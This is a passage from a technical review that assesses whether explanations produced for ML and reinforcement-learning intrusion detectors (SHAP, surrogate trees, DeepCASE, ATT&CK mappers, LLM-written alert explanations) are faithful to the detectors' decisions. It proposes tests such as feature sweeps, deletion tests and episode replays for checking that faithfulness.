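Larriva-Novo and colleagues considered training the agent by Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action, called its Q-value. The agent then takes the action with the highest Q-value. The researchers rejected Q-learning because its policy is deterministic and, they say, KernelExplainer needs a function that returns a probability distribution.

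KernelExplainer has no such requirement. According to the SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer explains "the output of any function" and accepts functions that return one or more numbers for each record. The documentation mentions probabilities only for an optional setting that converts them to another scale. A Q-network returns one number for each action before the agent picks the action with the largest number, and KernelSHAP can explain those numbers. A deterministic function is also easier to explain than a random one, because the same input always gives the same output.

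The objection is even weaker when each episode has one step. If the reward is 1 for the correct category and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for naming a category is the probability that it is correct. Q-learning would therefore have estimated the probabilities that Larriva-Novo and colleagues wanted. Jaeger and Geiger trained an image classifier this way by replacing the cross-entropy loss with squared error. It reached 95.4 percent accuracy, compared with 95.1 percent for cross-entropy.

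Later work on intrusion detection confirms that the restriction was unnecessary. *Communication-Aware Quantum-Inspired Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Resilient V2X Intrusion Detection and Mitigation* (2026) applied SHAP directly to a Q-value. *Dueling Deep Q-Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Luna, Niure Kandel and colleagues, 2026) also used SHAP on a Q-learning detector. *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026) used KernelSHAP on a PPO policy, but explained the network's raw scores before their conversion to probabilities.

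### Tests that would settle whether the rules describe the policy

Larriva-Novo and colleagues report no test of faithfulness. They measured how well the models classified attacks and then interpreted the SHAP charts. They did not replace highly ranked features to see whether the agent's answers changed, compare the rankings with random ones, or run the suggested rules on new flows. They also give no evidence of how accurately KernelSHAP estimated the Shapley values, and the value ranges depend on a further averaging step that Shapley theory does not cover.

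The time-to-live rule would be the easiest to check. A researcher could set the time-to-live of each test flow to every value from 0 to 255 and record the agent's probability for "analysis". Protocols don't tie this feature to the others, so the altered flows would remain possible. If the rule describes the policy, the probability should be higher below 63.75 than above it for most flows, and change near that value. If it changes at 100 or 200 instead, the cut-off is an artefact of the intervals.

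This sweep would take little compute. It needs 1.28 million evaluations of the policy for 5,000 flows. KernelSHAP with SHAP's default settings needs more than a billion for the same flows, because it uses at least 2,104 masks for a flow with 28 features and fills in each mask from all 100 baseline records.

The connection counts need more care because several of them describe the same recent traffic. For example, the number of connections from one computer to another cannot exceed the total number to the second computer. A researcher should therefore copy the whole group of counts from another real flow, once from a flow inside the suggested range and once from a flow outside it. Copying the counts from randomly chosen flows would provide a control. The researcher should also report the share of flows in which the probability moved in the predicted direction, because a minority of flows with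 large effects could account for the average.

The complete rule should also be tested for fidelity on flows that were not used to create it. The test should compare the rule with the agent's labels by measuring the share of rule-matching flows that the agent labels "analysis" and the share of flows labeled "analysis" by the agent that match the rule. If both shares are high, the rule summarizes the policy's outputs well. Running the rule on the discarded normal traffic would show how much harmless traffic it would block.

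A researcher could repeat the explanation with different numbers of intervals, different K-means summaries and protocol columns that switch together. The SHAP version also matters, because newer releases select only ten features for each explanation by default. To test whether reinforcement learning affected what the detector bases its decisions on, the researcher could train several PPO agents and several ordinary networks of the same size on the same data, then run the same interventions on each. If the ordinary networks' responses differed from the agents' no more than the agents' differed from one another, the training method would have had no detectable effect on the behavior that SHAP was meant to explain.

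## What must be explained when a detector's decisions affect what happens next?

The agent that Larriva-Novo and colleagues trained labelled one flow at a time, and its label had no effect on the next flow. A system that can block traffic changes the traffic it receives later. Once it blocks a connection, there is no record of what that connection would have done, and a customer it has wrongly blocked may keep retrying and start to look like an attacker. An explanation of such a system's decision may therefore need to cover later consequences as well as the current flow.

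### States, actions and Q-values

Suppose a detector can pass, inspect or block each new connection. Its state is the information available at that moment, such as the connection's features and the load on the server. After each action it receives a reward, which might be 1 for serving a customer and −10 for a break-in. The return is the discounted total of all later rewards,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

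where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action's Q-value estimates this return, assuming that the agent follows its policy afterwards.

For example, passing a connection might give an immediate reward of 1 but carry a 20 percent chance of a break-in two steps later, which has a reward of −10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and ignoring all other rewards, Q(pass) is 1 − 0.2 × 0.81 × 10 = −0.62. If blocking gives a reward of 0, the agent should block, even though passing gives a higher immediate reward.

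Someone who asks for an explanation of such an agent could be asking any of four questions:

- Why did the agent take this action? The answer concerns the policy's output in one state.
- Why does it expect this much future reward? The answer concerns a Q-value, which is a prediction and may be wrong.
- Which past events mattered? The answer concerns an episode, such as one attack from the first scan to its containment.
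- How did training produce this policy? The answer concerns the updates that shaped the agent, not any one decision.

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) found that earlier work often left unclear whether it explained an agent's behaviour, its predictions, or its outcomes (the rewards it actually goes on to collect). They separate the three, and each needs its own value function v(S). For behaviour, *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines v(S) as the expected probability of an action when the agent knows only the features in S.

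*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) shows that Shapley values for a Q-value explain it only as a prediction, and only if we assume the agent will still see every feature when it acts. Hiding the number of failed logins from the calculation shows how much the predicted Q-value depends on that number, but not how many more attacks would succeed if the agent had to work without it.

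### Explaining a Q-value or explaining a choice

Suppose Q(block) = 2.0 and Q(pass) = 1.5, so the agent blocks. Two features differ from the baseline. The rest of the network is quiet, which raises the expected reward of both actions by 1. The source also has many failed logins, which raises the expected reward of blocking and lowers that of passing.

| | Q(block) | Q(pass) | Q(block) − Q(pass) |
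|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Quiet network | +1.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Failed logins | +0.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An attribution on Q(block) ranks the quiet network first. An attribution on the difference gives it 0, because Shapley values are linear:

φ(Q(block) − Q(pass)) = φ(Q(block)) − φ(Q(pass)) = 1 − 1 = 0.

Both attributions are correct for the quantity they explain, but only the second is faithful to the agent's choice. Resetting the quiet network to its baseline gives 1.0 for blocking and 0.5 for passing, so the agent still blocks. Resetting the failed logins gives 1.3 for blocking and 1.8 for passing, so the agent passes the connection. An analyst who read the first explanation would wrongly think the agent blocked the connection because the network was quiet.

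If the agent can also inspect a connection, its choice involves more than one comparison. Suppose Q(inspect) is 1.9 and the failed logins add 0.7 to both Q(inspect) and Q(block). The failed logins then explain why the agent didn't pass the connection, but not why it blocked the connection instead of inspecting it.

The same problem affects the raw scores, or logits, that a policy network converts to probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks*, the agent's belief that an attacker was evading detection contributed −252,899 to a logit. The study interprets this as restraint that prevents early escalation. That holds only if the logits of the competing actions did not fall by a similar amount.

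### A Q-learner that never touches traffic

Mwiga, Dida and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Convolution Neural Network and Deep Q-Network Optimization-Based Intrusion Detection*, built a detector called GCN-DQN that uses Q-learning but does not act on traffic. It links flows with similar features into a graph and classifies each flow with the help of its neighbours. Attention weights set how much each neighbour counts. When the training loss is too high, a deep Q-network (DQN) chooses one of four actions: raise the attention weights by 0.05, lower them by 0.05, reset them, or leave them alone. Its reward is the fall in the loss,

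rₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ.

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the first loss minus the last. The Q-values therefore estimate how much further the loss will fall, not whether blocking a flow would stop an attack.

Mwiga and colleagues used SHAP and LIME to explain the classifier's output, not the DQN's choices. On UNSW-NB15, SHAP ranked the flow's duration first and the destination's initial TCP sequence number second. They read the second result as a sign that the sequence number helps reveal abnormal connections. But operating systems normally make this number hard to predict, so its exact value should reveal little about an attack. The detector may be using the number to separate TCP flows from other flows, which don't have one. If so, swapping the numbers of two TCP flows should barely change the output, which could be tested.

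Mwiga and colleagues report no test of faithfulness. Adding the DQN raised accuracy on UNSW-NB15 from 92 to 97 percent, but this does not show whether the explanations are faithful. The graph also complicates any test, because changing a flow's features can change which flows are its neighbours. They do not specify whether the explainers rebuilt the graph after each change.

### Agents that allow or block

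Cheung, Claypoole and colleagues, in *EIReLaND*, trained response agents that allow or block connections. In their main example, a flood of connection requests, the agent receives a reward after every 10 to 100 addresses, equal to the number of correct decisions minus the number of incorrect ones. A completed TCP handshake is the system's only evidence that a connection was genuine, and blocking a connection prevents the handshake from completing. So they allowed every connection during training, whatever the agent recommended.

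This gave the agent reliable rewards, but its decisions could not change the traffic it saw while learning. The policies it learned depended on the individual address and largely ignored the server's processor and memory use. Explaining one decision at a time was therefore reasonable, as it was for the one-step PPO detector.

Cheung and colleagues used four techniques. The first was a decision tree that imitates the policy. In the easiest case, it produced a single rule, which allowed an address if its first number was at most 55. That is halfway between 10, the first number of the harmless addresses, and 100, the lowest first number of the malicious ones. In the next case, the rule cut the second number at 127.5, halfway between the highest harmless value, 105, and the lowest malicious one, 150. Decision tree software usually places its cuts at such midpoints, so the tree shows that the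 policy separates the two groups but not where in the gap the policy switches.

In a harder case, a map of the tree's decisions showed that the policy allowed the harmless subnets but also, wrongly, the malicious addresses immediately around them. Cheung and colleagues caution that each branch shows only the majority action, so a tree can hide a consistent minority of mistakes. They do not report a fidelity score.

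The second and third techniques plotted the policy's decisions and its probability that an address was malicious against the numbers in the address. Because the policy has so few inputs, these plots come close to showing it directly, and Cheung and colleagues found them more useful than attributions.

In an experiment on an attack that exhausts a web server, the fourth technique, Integrated Gradients, gave the second number of the address the largest attribution for every malicious address, even those the agent wrongly allowed. Yet the mistakes clustered at extreme values of the third and fourth numbers, which had small attributions. One possible explanation is that a small contribution can decide a close case. If the second number raises the probability of "malicious" from 0 to 0.6 and the third lowers it by 0.15, the result is 0.45. The agent blocks only at 0.5 or above, so the third number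 causes the mistake. One test would be to replace the third and fourth numbers and check whether the agent then blocks the address.

### A tree that could not imitate the policy

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tests a response agent that has a stronger effect on later events. The agent defends a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours by shutting hosts down or cutting them off from other parts of the network. Compromised hosts and active defences both add to its penalty at every step, so the penalty for one unnecessary shutdown keeps growing. Simulated users triggered false alerts, and Nyberg and colleagues suspect that dealing with these sometimes gave the attacker more time.

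Nyberg and colleagues tried to explain an agent by training a decision tree to imitate it. They concluded that the tree did not fully represent the agent's policy, but they do not report the tree's fidelity. The agent identifies hosts by their type and their relations to other parts of the network, so it can work on networks of different sizes. The tree's inputs were tied to one network. For example, the tree might learn a rule about the payroll server where the policy has a general rule for any host in a similar position.

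### Explanations as part of training

*DeepXplain* (Phan and Bauschert, 2026) also describes a response agent that can isolate hosts, revoke credentials and block traffic during a long intrusion. The agent represents system activity as a graph, estimates the stage of the attack, and uses PPO to learn which action to take. GNNExplainer selects the part of the graph that supports the stage estimate, and gradients show which earlier time steps affected that estimate. A third explanation, the only one that directly concerns the action, uses the gradient of the chosen action's probability to show which parts of the agent's internal state influenced the choice.

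The agent learns to maximise

J = J_RL − 0.1 × L_align + 0.05 × Conf,

where J_RL is the usual objective. L_align is the squared distance between the explanation of the action and another built from the graph explanation and the stage estimate. Conf, the "confidence" of the explanations, rises when they are complete, concentrated on a few time steps, and consistent with each other.

Phan and Bauschert compared DeepXplain with their earlier agent, DeepStage, to which they added explanations after training. DeepXplain had a higher success rate against attacks (89.6 percent, up from 84.7) and higher explanation confidence (0.86, up from 0.71). The higher confidence is weak evidence of faithfulness because DeepXplain's training rewards confidence directly. Without that reward, confidence was only 0.74.

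Phan and Bauschert's fidelity score is more informative. It measures how much the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the highlighted parts are removed, and it rose from 0.62 to 0.79. But the two scores come from different policies, and the audit of privacy-preserving detectors showed that a change in the model can raise such scores by itself. Phan and Bauschert report no comparison with randomly removed parts. They also don't specify whether the prediction is the attack stage or the action, and the agent might take the same action even if it became less certain of the stage.

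*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses interpretability signals both in training and to decide whether an action may go ahead. An unfaithful explanation could then block a good response or permit a bad one, even if it misleads no analyst.

### How training produced an attacker

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, studied simulated attackers, not detectors. Their agents break into networks of up to 500 machines in CyberBattleSim, a Microsoft simulator. Their multi-layer framework follows the agent's broad strategy and its preferences between actions as training proceeds. One of its main signals is the temporal-difference error,

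δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. A large error means that the reward and the next state did not match the agent's earlier estimate.

These signals can reveal problems before the total reward does. In one PPO run on the largest network, the policy almost stopped exploring between episodes 19 and 25, while its rewards were still improving. Performance later collapsed, and the agent ended up repeatedly favouring connections to a Git service.

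Goel and colleagues also ran SHAP and LIME on the policy at episodes 10 and 25. Both methods showed scattered influences at first, and later a strong influence from successful attempts to identify Linux machines. The comparison table rates SHAP and LIME "low" and the new framework "high", though Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are not directly comparable. The table's criteria are about detecting changes during training, so a low rating is not evidence that SHAP misdescribed the policy at episode 25.

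The framework's own summaries can mislead about individual choices, because it averages Q-values over states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action X | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Action Y | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Action Z | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Action X has the highest average, but an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value never chooses it.

In a further experiment, Goel and colleagues disabled the agent's best action twice during training. The first time, the temporal-difference error rose about sevenfold, while the reward dipped only briefly. The error therefore revealed a disruption that was mostly hidden in the reward. The agent could also learn a substitute, so the favoured action was not essential to its success. Like retraining a detector without a feature, this experiment shows what the agent can learn to do instead, but it does not explain why the earlier policy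 made a particular choice.

### Finding the steps that mattered

An analyst reviewing a failed defence may want to know which of several hundred decisions let the attacker through. *AIRS*, by Yu, Guo and colleagues, trains a second model to predict an episode's final reward from its sequence of states. The model gives each step a weight, and the steps with the highest weights form the explanation. Yu and colleagues tested the method on four applications, including simulated attacks that spread through a network, and found that it had higher fidelity than earlier methods. It also helped them find two errors in CyberBattleSim's reward function, which Microsoft acknowledged.

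A step can help predict the outcome without having caused it. If an attacker steals a password at step 10 and uses it at step 50, the model may give step 50 a high weight because the damage is visible by then, although the agent could have prevented the damage only at step 10. The model's summary of each step also includes information from earlier steps, which makes this error more likely.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues intervene in the agent's behaviour instead. Their method, *StateMask*, trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones at as many steps as possible without reducing the final reward. The remaining steps are the critical ones. This is closer to a causal test, but it can miss a decision whose effects a later action can repair.

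### Testing explanations of a policy

A deletion test for a policy should record whether the action changes, as well as how far a score falls. In the Q-value example, removing the quiet network lowers Q(block) by 1 but does not change the action. A tester can measure how often removing the top-ranked features changes the action, and compare that rate with the rate for randomly chosen features. DeepXplain's fidelity test is the closest to this among these systems, but it measures a fall in confidence. Neither the GCN-DQN study nor the EIReLaND study reports an action-change test.

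A surrogate policy needs a different test, because one wrong action can lead to states that the original agent would never have reached. Nyberg and colleagues' agent checked for new events every 30 seconds, so it could make up to 240 decisions in two hours. If a surrogate tree agreed with the agent 98 percent of the time and its errors were independent, the tree would have less than a 1 percent chance of matching all 240 decisions. The tester should therefore use the tree to defend the network and compare its return with the agent's.

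A tree that always waited would match one of Nyberg and colleagues' agents in 94 percent of its decisions. Against an attacker that explored widely, with no simulated users, the agent's mean return was −7,779, compared with −11,020 for doing nothing. Against a more direct attacker, with users present, the agent's mean return was −5,812, compared with −2,883 for doing nothing. A surrogate can therefore get a higher return than the agent and still explain it poorly, so it should take similar actions and get a similar return under each set of conditions. Neither Nyberg and colleagues nor Cheung and colleagues report the return of their trees.

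To test an explanation that names critical steps, a tester can return the environment to one of those steps, force a different action, and let the episode continue. If the explanation is faithful, the final reward should change more than it does after the same intervention at random steps. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) reports that researchers commonly test fidelity by disturbing the states an explanation marks as critical and measuring the loss of performance, and cites the StateMask experiments as an example. None of the five studies of GCN-DQN, EIReLaND, DeepXplain, the simulated attackers or the tree imitation reports replaying episodes from critical states.

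Replays are easier in a simulator than on a realistic network. Nyberg and colleagues' test network can return to a saved state, but they let it settle for half an hour before each episode, and a wait that long would disrupt an attack already in progress. Results also vary widely between runs. The agent that averaged −7,779 had a standard deviation of 5,723, so a tester would need many replays from each step to separate the effect of one action from chance.

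## Do attack categories and written reasons attached to an alert reflect the detector's decision?

Many alerts reach an analyst with an attack name, such as "brute force", or a few sentences of explanation instead of a list of attributions. Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (*eX-NIDS*, 2025) argue that attributions are hard to interpret without a background in machine learning and leave out useful outside knowledge, such as the reputation of an address. A name or written explanation is easier to use, but it can reflect the detector's decision only if whatever produced it received information from the detector.

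| Source of the category | What it works from | What it receives from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's output class | The flow | The result of the full computation |
| A cluster of similar alerts | Alerts or their explanations | The type of alert, or the attributions if the clusters use them |
| A mapping to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' techniques | Detection rules, logs or system activity | The detection logic if the detector is a readable rule, otherwise often nothing |
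| A language model | A prompt | Whatever the prompt contains |

When a classifier outputs "denial of service", the label faithfully reflects its decision because the classifier computed that label. The label doesn't explain the decision, which is why Larriva-Novo and colleagues tried to attach value ranges to each attack class. Anomaly detectors such as Kitsune have no attack classes, so any attack name on their alerts comes from a later step.

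### A correct name for an alert with another cause

Suppose an anomaly detector measures only traffic volume and raises an alert above 1,000 packets a minute. An attacker guesses passwords on a remote login server, producing 3,000 packets a minute and 200 failed logins. Another program then finds the failed logins in the server's log and labels the alert "brute force".

The label correctly names the attack but doesn't explain the detector's decision, because the detector would have given the same score if every login had succeeded. A nightly backup can raise the same alert, and an attacker who tries one password a minute raises none. An engineer who sees "brute force" on a series of correct alerts may conclude that the detector recognises password guessing, and switch off an older rule that counts failed logins.

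*Towards Understanding Alerts raised by Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2024) includes a milder case from CIC-IDS2017. The detector is an autoencoder, which doesn't assign attack categories, so the name "Web attack: Brute Force" presumably comes from the dataset's labels. The flagged request went to a login page and was the 84th on its connection. The explainer's top five features were the browser, the operating system, the server's status code, the matching status message, and the number of requests on the connection. Only the number of requests clearly suggests repeated guessing. The browser and operating system may have stood out because few machines in the normal traffic used that combination.

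Lanvin and colleagues also cluster alerts by their explanations, so the categories can carry information from the detector. If the explanations are faithful, an analyst who names a cluster is naming alerts that the detector raised for similar reasons. The explanations also revealed a labelling error in the dataset. Many apparent false alarms had odd connection states among their top features, and Lanvin and colleagues traced these alarms to a port scan that nobody had labelled as an attack.

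### How DeepCASE groups alerts

DeepCASE clusters alerts by their context, meaning the alerts that came before them on the same machine. As van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, in *DEEPCASE*, describe it, the system works in five steps:

1. It takes up to ten earlier alerts from the same machine within a day.
2. A neural network gives each earlier alert an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network learns these weights by trying to predict the type of the current alert from the weighted earlier ones.
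3. If the prediction is poor, DeepCASE freezes the part of the network that makes it and adjusts the weights to make the actual alert as likely as possible. If that also fails, the alert goes to an analyst.
4. It adds up the weights for each type of earlier alert and clusters alerts with similar totals.
5. An analyst examines a sample from each cluster and assigns a risk level, which later alerts that match the cluster receive automatically.

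For two lists of totals, x and y, the distance is

d(x, y) = Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|,

and alerts count as neighbours at 0.1 or less. If one alert has weights of 0.70 on failed logins and 0.30 on a port scan, and another has 0.66 and 0.34, their distance is 0.08.

DeepCASE receives the types of the alerts, but not the scores or reasons behind them. If a different detector raised the same alerts under the same names, DeepCASE would give them the same categories. Its attention weights can therefore explain only its own decision.

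The weights partly reflect the detector's decision because they determine which cluster an alert joins. But the network learned them to predict the next alert, not to judge risk, and step 3 can replace the weights the network first computed with ones that would have given the correct prediction. An analyst assigns the risk level, and the analyst's reasons don't appear in the weights.

In a month of data from 20 organisations, DeepCASE formed 1,642 clusters. Of these, 238 contained alerts with different risk levels, and they held a third of all clustered alerts, so a cluster's label can be wrong for some of its members. Over the following months, the system classified 87 percent of alerts automatically, with 91.5 percent accuracy. When van Ede and colleagues gave every earlier alert the same weight, it classified only 81 percent automatically, but accuracy was still 91.3 percent. The learned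 weights therefore help DeepCASE match more alerts to clusters, but many labels may not depend on which earlier alert had the most weight.

### Tuning, imbalance and expert agreement

In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million Suricata alerts from an educational institution. Only 616 of the alerts came from attacks, all of them replayed for the study. On the full data, DeepCASE left nearly all the attack alerts for an analyst to classify and misclassified most of the few it labeled.

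Security centres often tune their systems by switching off noisy rules, so Teuwen and colleagues simulated three levels of tuning. The macro F1 score was 0.50 without tuning and 0.49, 0.80 and 0.85 as tuning became more aggressive. To find out why, they built control datasets that varied in size, variety of contexts and number of alert types, and ran a regression on 80 results. The outcome variable was a version of F1 that counts an attack alert passed to an analyst as a success and a harmless one as a failure. With all variables on the same scale, the imbalance between attack and harmless alerts had a coefficient of −1.03, compared with −0.04 for the variety of contexts. Dataset size and the number of alert types had no significant effect.

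Teuwen and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficient may partly reflect the imbalance between alert types, a related variable they dropped because it overlapped too much with the others. They also chose new DeepCASE settings for each dataset. With the original settings, the most aggressive tuning gave a macro F1 of only 0.45, so removing noisy rules was not enough by itself.

To assess DeepCASE's explanations, Teuwen and colleagues had an expert from the security centre rate how relevant each earlier alert was to each attack alert, from 0 to 1. They compared these ratings with DeepCASE's weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have nothing in common. About a quarter of the explanations matched the expert's ratings exactly and about half scored at least 0.75, but on the untuned data about 30 percent scored 0.25 or less. Tuning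 usually brought DeepCASE's weights closer to the expert's ratings.

This agreement is weak evidence of plausibility and is not evidence of faithfulness. Teuwen and colleagues report that a second expert agreed with the first about as much as DeepCASE did, and they draw no strong conclusion. The experts had the most trouble when no earlier alert seemed relevant. In those cases, an expert can rate every alert 0, but DeepCASE's weights must still add up to 1, and cosine similarity is undefined for a list of zeros.

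Tuning could also raise the similarity without improving the weights. Suppose the expert considers one type of earlier alert relevant and DeepCASE spreads its attention evenly over n types. The cosine similarity is then 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten types and 0.71 for two. If tuning left fewer types in each context, even uninformative weights would have a higher similarity. Calculating the similarity for equal weights would be a useful control. A deletion test would remove the earlier alert with the highest weight and check whether DeepCASE still chose the same cluster.

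### Mapping alerts to ATT&CK

An ATT&CK label can draw on information from the detector when the detector is a readable rule. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to map the rules that security centres run over their logs to ATT&CK techniques. The system extracts names and addresses from a rule, searches the web for information about them, translates the rule into plain English, and proposes up to 11 techniques before discarding the least relevant. On rules from Splunk, a log-search product, the system with GPT-4-Turbo found about three quarters of the techniques that Splunk's researchers had assigned (a recall of 0.75).

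These labels still include information that the detector doesn't use. One rule matches a program called soaphound.exe run with certain options. Attackers use this program to list the accounts and machines in a Windows network, which is useful for an analyst to know, but the rule only matches text. The labels are also assigned to the rule rather than to each alert, so if a rule fires on either of two conditions, all its alerts get the same technique labels whichever condition was met.

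Other systems assign attack categories and write reasons without consulting the detector. In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) record what programs do on a Linux machine, reduce the record to a graph of processes and commands, and ask a language model for five candidate ATT&CK techniques with a reason for each. They assume that something else has already found the time of the attack, and nothing from that detector enters the prompt. On 347 scripted attacks, the best locally run model included the correct technique among its five candidates 66.6 percent of the time, compared with 90.9 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. For the exact sub-technique, the figures were 46.3 and 74.8 percent.

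These scores compare a label with the attack that took place, so they would be the same whichever detector had raised the alert. If one detector reacts to volume and another counts failed logins, both could flag the same password-guessing attack. A perfect mapper would label both alerts "brute force" and score 100 percent, although the label describes what only the second detector responded to. The written reasons have the same limit. Lupinacci and colleagues ask the model to use the sequence of commands to justify the mapping, so even a good justification explains why the activity fits a technique, not why the detector raised an alert.

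### A language model that sees only the flow

Houssel and colleagues' system, eX-NIDS, prompts a language model to explain why an intrusion detection system flagged a flow. The basic prompt contains a statement that the flow has been flagged as malicious, a request for an explanation that cites specific feature values, a note that malicious traffic departs from normal patterns, and the flow's fields. The augmented prompt adds field definitions, protocol names, and information about the addresses, including their locations, reputations and previous connections. Neither prompt contains a score, an attribution or a description of the detector.

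The errors with the basic prompt fell into three groups:

- Hallucinations, such as feature values that differ from those in the prompt.
- Misunderstood features, such as treating the name of a packet-size field as evidence that packets of that size were present.
- Misread values, such as calling source port 54611 unusual when computers routinely pick such ports for outgoing connections.

Two experts checked explanations of 50 malicious flows from a version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018. An explanation passed a criterion only if it contained no errors under that criterion.

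| Model and prompt | Arguments correct | Features cited correctly | No invented or false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, basic | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3, augmented | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4, basic | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, augmented | 80% | 100% | 92% |

The extra information nearly eliminated errors about features, but Llama 3's arguments were still wrong in most explanations. Citing a feature correctly also doesn't guarantee a sound explanation. For example, GPT-4's published explanation from the augmented prompt treats a duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, about 71 minutes, as a sign of unauthorised access. That duration is almost certainly a recording error. Two other fields in the same flow give 47 milliseconds, which also fits the recorded throughput, and a 32-bit microsecond counter shows the longer figure when it falls 47 milliseconds below zero. The explanation also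 describes having the flags that open and close a connection in one flow as unusual, although an ordinary completed connection has both.

None of these checks involves a detector. Houssel and colleagues took the flows from the dataset's malicious records and named no detector in the evaluation. Even in live use, two detectors that flagged the same flow for different reasons would produce identical prompts, so the model could not distinguish between the detectors. The model explains why the flow might be malicious. In the published example, its first argument is that the source address has a history of password guessing, which is information not available to a detector that uses only the flow's statistics.

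The prompt also assumes the alert is correct. Houssel and colleagues tested only malicious flows, so their results don't show what the models would write about a false alarm. A model asked why a harmless flow is malicious may well give reasons that could persuade an analyst to keep investigating.

### Text written from attributions

Giving the language model attributions links its text to the detector, but either the attributions or the language model can introduce errors. Awasthi and colleagues describe the first risk as "garbage in, garbage out", because a fluent model turns poor attributions into a well-written but misleading account. Their system, HiFi-XAI, passes the ten highest-ranked features to Gemma 2B, a small language model that they trained further on 10,000 generated descriptions of attacks. If the attributions credit a feature that the detector never reads, as conditional Shapley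 values can, the text will repeat the mistake.

Awasthi and colleagues compared the model's text with 100 descriptions that people wrote from the same structured summaries. The text scored 0.91 for shared word sequences and 0.99 for similarity of meaning. These scores show that the model writes what a person would write from the summary, but they don't show that the summary matches the detector's decision. One published output describes a "Denial-of-Service (DoS) or reconnaissance scan" that uses floods of packets. It cites no feature values that an analyst could check and doesn't specify which of the two attacks the detector found.

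Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026), in *ExAI5G*, give the language model more information. Their detector is a neural network that sorts 5G network traffic into nine classes. Each prompt contains the predicted class, a rule from a surrogate tree, and the five features with the largest Integrated Gradients attributions, along with their values.

The surrogate matches the detector on 99.7 percent of test records, but benign traffic and two kinds of denial of service make up 99.7 percent of those records. For a rare attack such as device spoofing, the rule in the prompt may therefore not reflect how the detector decides.

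The prompt introduces another error. It instructs the model to describe a feature's value as "high", "large", "elevated" or "a key indicator" if its attribution is positive, and as "low", "small", "absent" or "not a concern" if it is negative. But the sign of an attribution doesn't indicate whether the value is high or low. Sheikhi and colleagues use a baseline of average values, so the attribution is

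(value − average) × average gradient.

If a time-to-live is 2 units below average and the gradient is −0.1, the attribution is +0.2. The low value has raised the score, but the instruction allows the model to describe that value as high.

Sheikhi and colleagues measure "attribution faithfulness" by checking whether the wording follows this instruction, and the four language models scored between 0.91 and 0.99. Yet for one benign record, three models called a connection time of 519 seconds low and the fourth called it high. In an explanation they single out as high quality, Phi-4 wrote that a feature strongly supported the attack label because its attribution was negative, which gets the sign backwards.

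The text can also hide a fault that the attributions reveal. The detector's most influential feature was the time since the capture began, and the third most influential was an identifier that numbers each connection. Both suggest that the detector may have learned when the attacks took place in the recording. Gemma 3 described a connection identifier of 598,269 as "a high volume of connections". An analyst who read that would see a convincing reason for a denial-of-service alert, although the raw attribution might lead an engineer to suspect a shortcut.

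Two security experts rated 20 of these explanations for faithfulness and gave the four models between 3.3 and 4.1 out of 5. They saw the predicted class and the text but not the attributions, so they could judge only whether the text seemed focused and consistent. Another language model rated the explanations' usefulness and scored every model higher than the experts did. Sheikhi and colleagues conclude that people should stay involved in evaluation.

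Explanations are easier to test when the detector reads text, as in NLLog, where Ndichu and colleagues could delete sentences. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) uses a language model as the detector and requires explanations to copy their evidence exactly from the input. Every copied item did appear in the input, and the explanations cited every designated high-risk item that occurred. A program that listed risky items could do as well without consulting the detector, so the study also measures sufficiency and comprehensiveness, which test whether the cited evidence affects the detector's decision.

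### Changing the detector while the alert stays the same

A direct way to test an attack category or written reason is to change the detector, keep the alert the same, and see whether the explanation changes. A researcher could train one detector without the time-to-live and another without the ports, then select flows that both label as the same attack with similar scores. Changing one feature at a time would confirm that the detectors rely on different features. The researcher would then produce a category or text for each detector's alerts and compare them.

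Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researcher should run each case several times. The texts for the two detectors should differ more than repeated texts for one detector do if they reflect each detector's decision. No such difference is expected for eX-NIDS, because both detectors lead to the same prompt. DeepCASE would also return the same category for both detectors if the earlier alerts stayed the same.

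A difference in the text is necessary but not sufficient, since a model could change its wording without changing its reasons. The features named in the text should change to those the new detector uses. If they don't, the researcher can give the language model attributions from a different alert while keeping the flow and the class the same. If the text still names the original features, the model is ignoring the attributions and writing from the flow or from general knowledge. If the text follows the substituted attributions, the model is using what it is given, and the explainer that produced the original attributions needs a deletion test.

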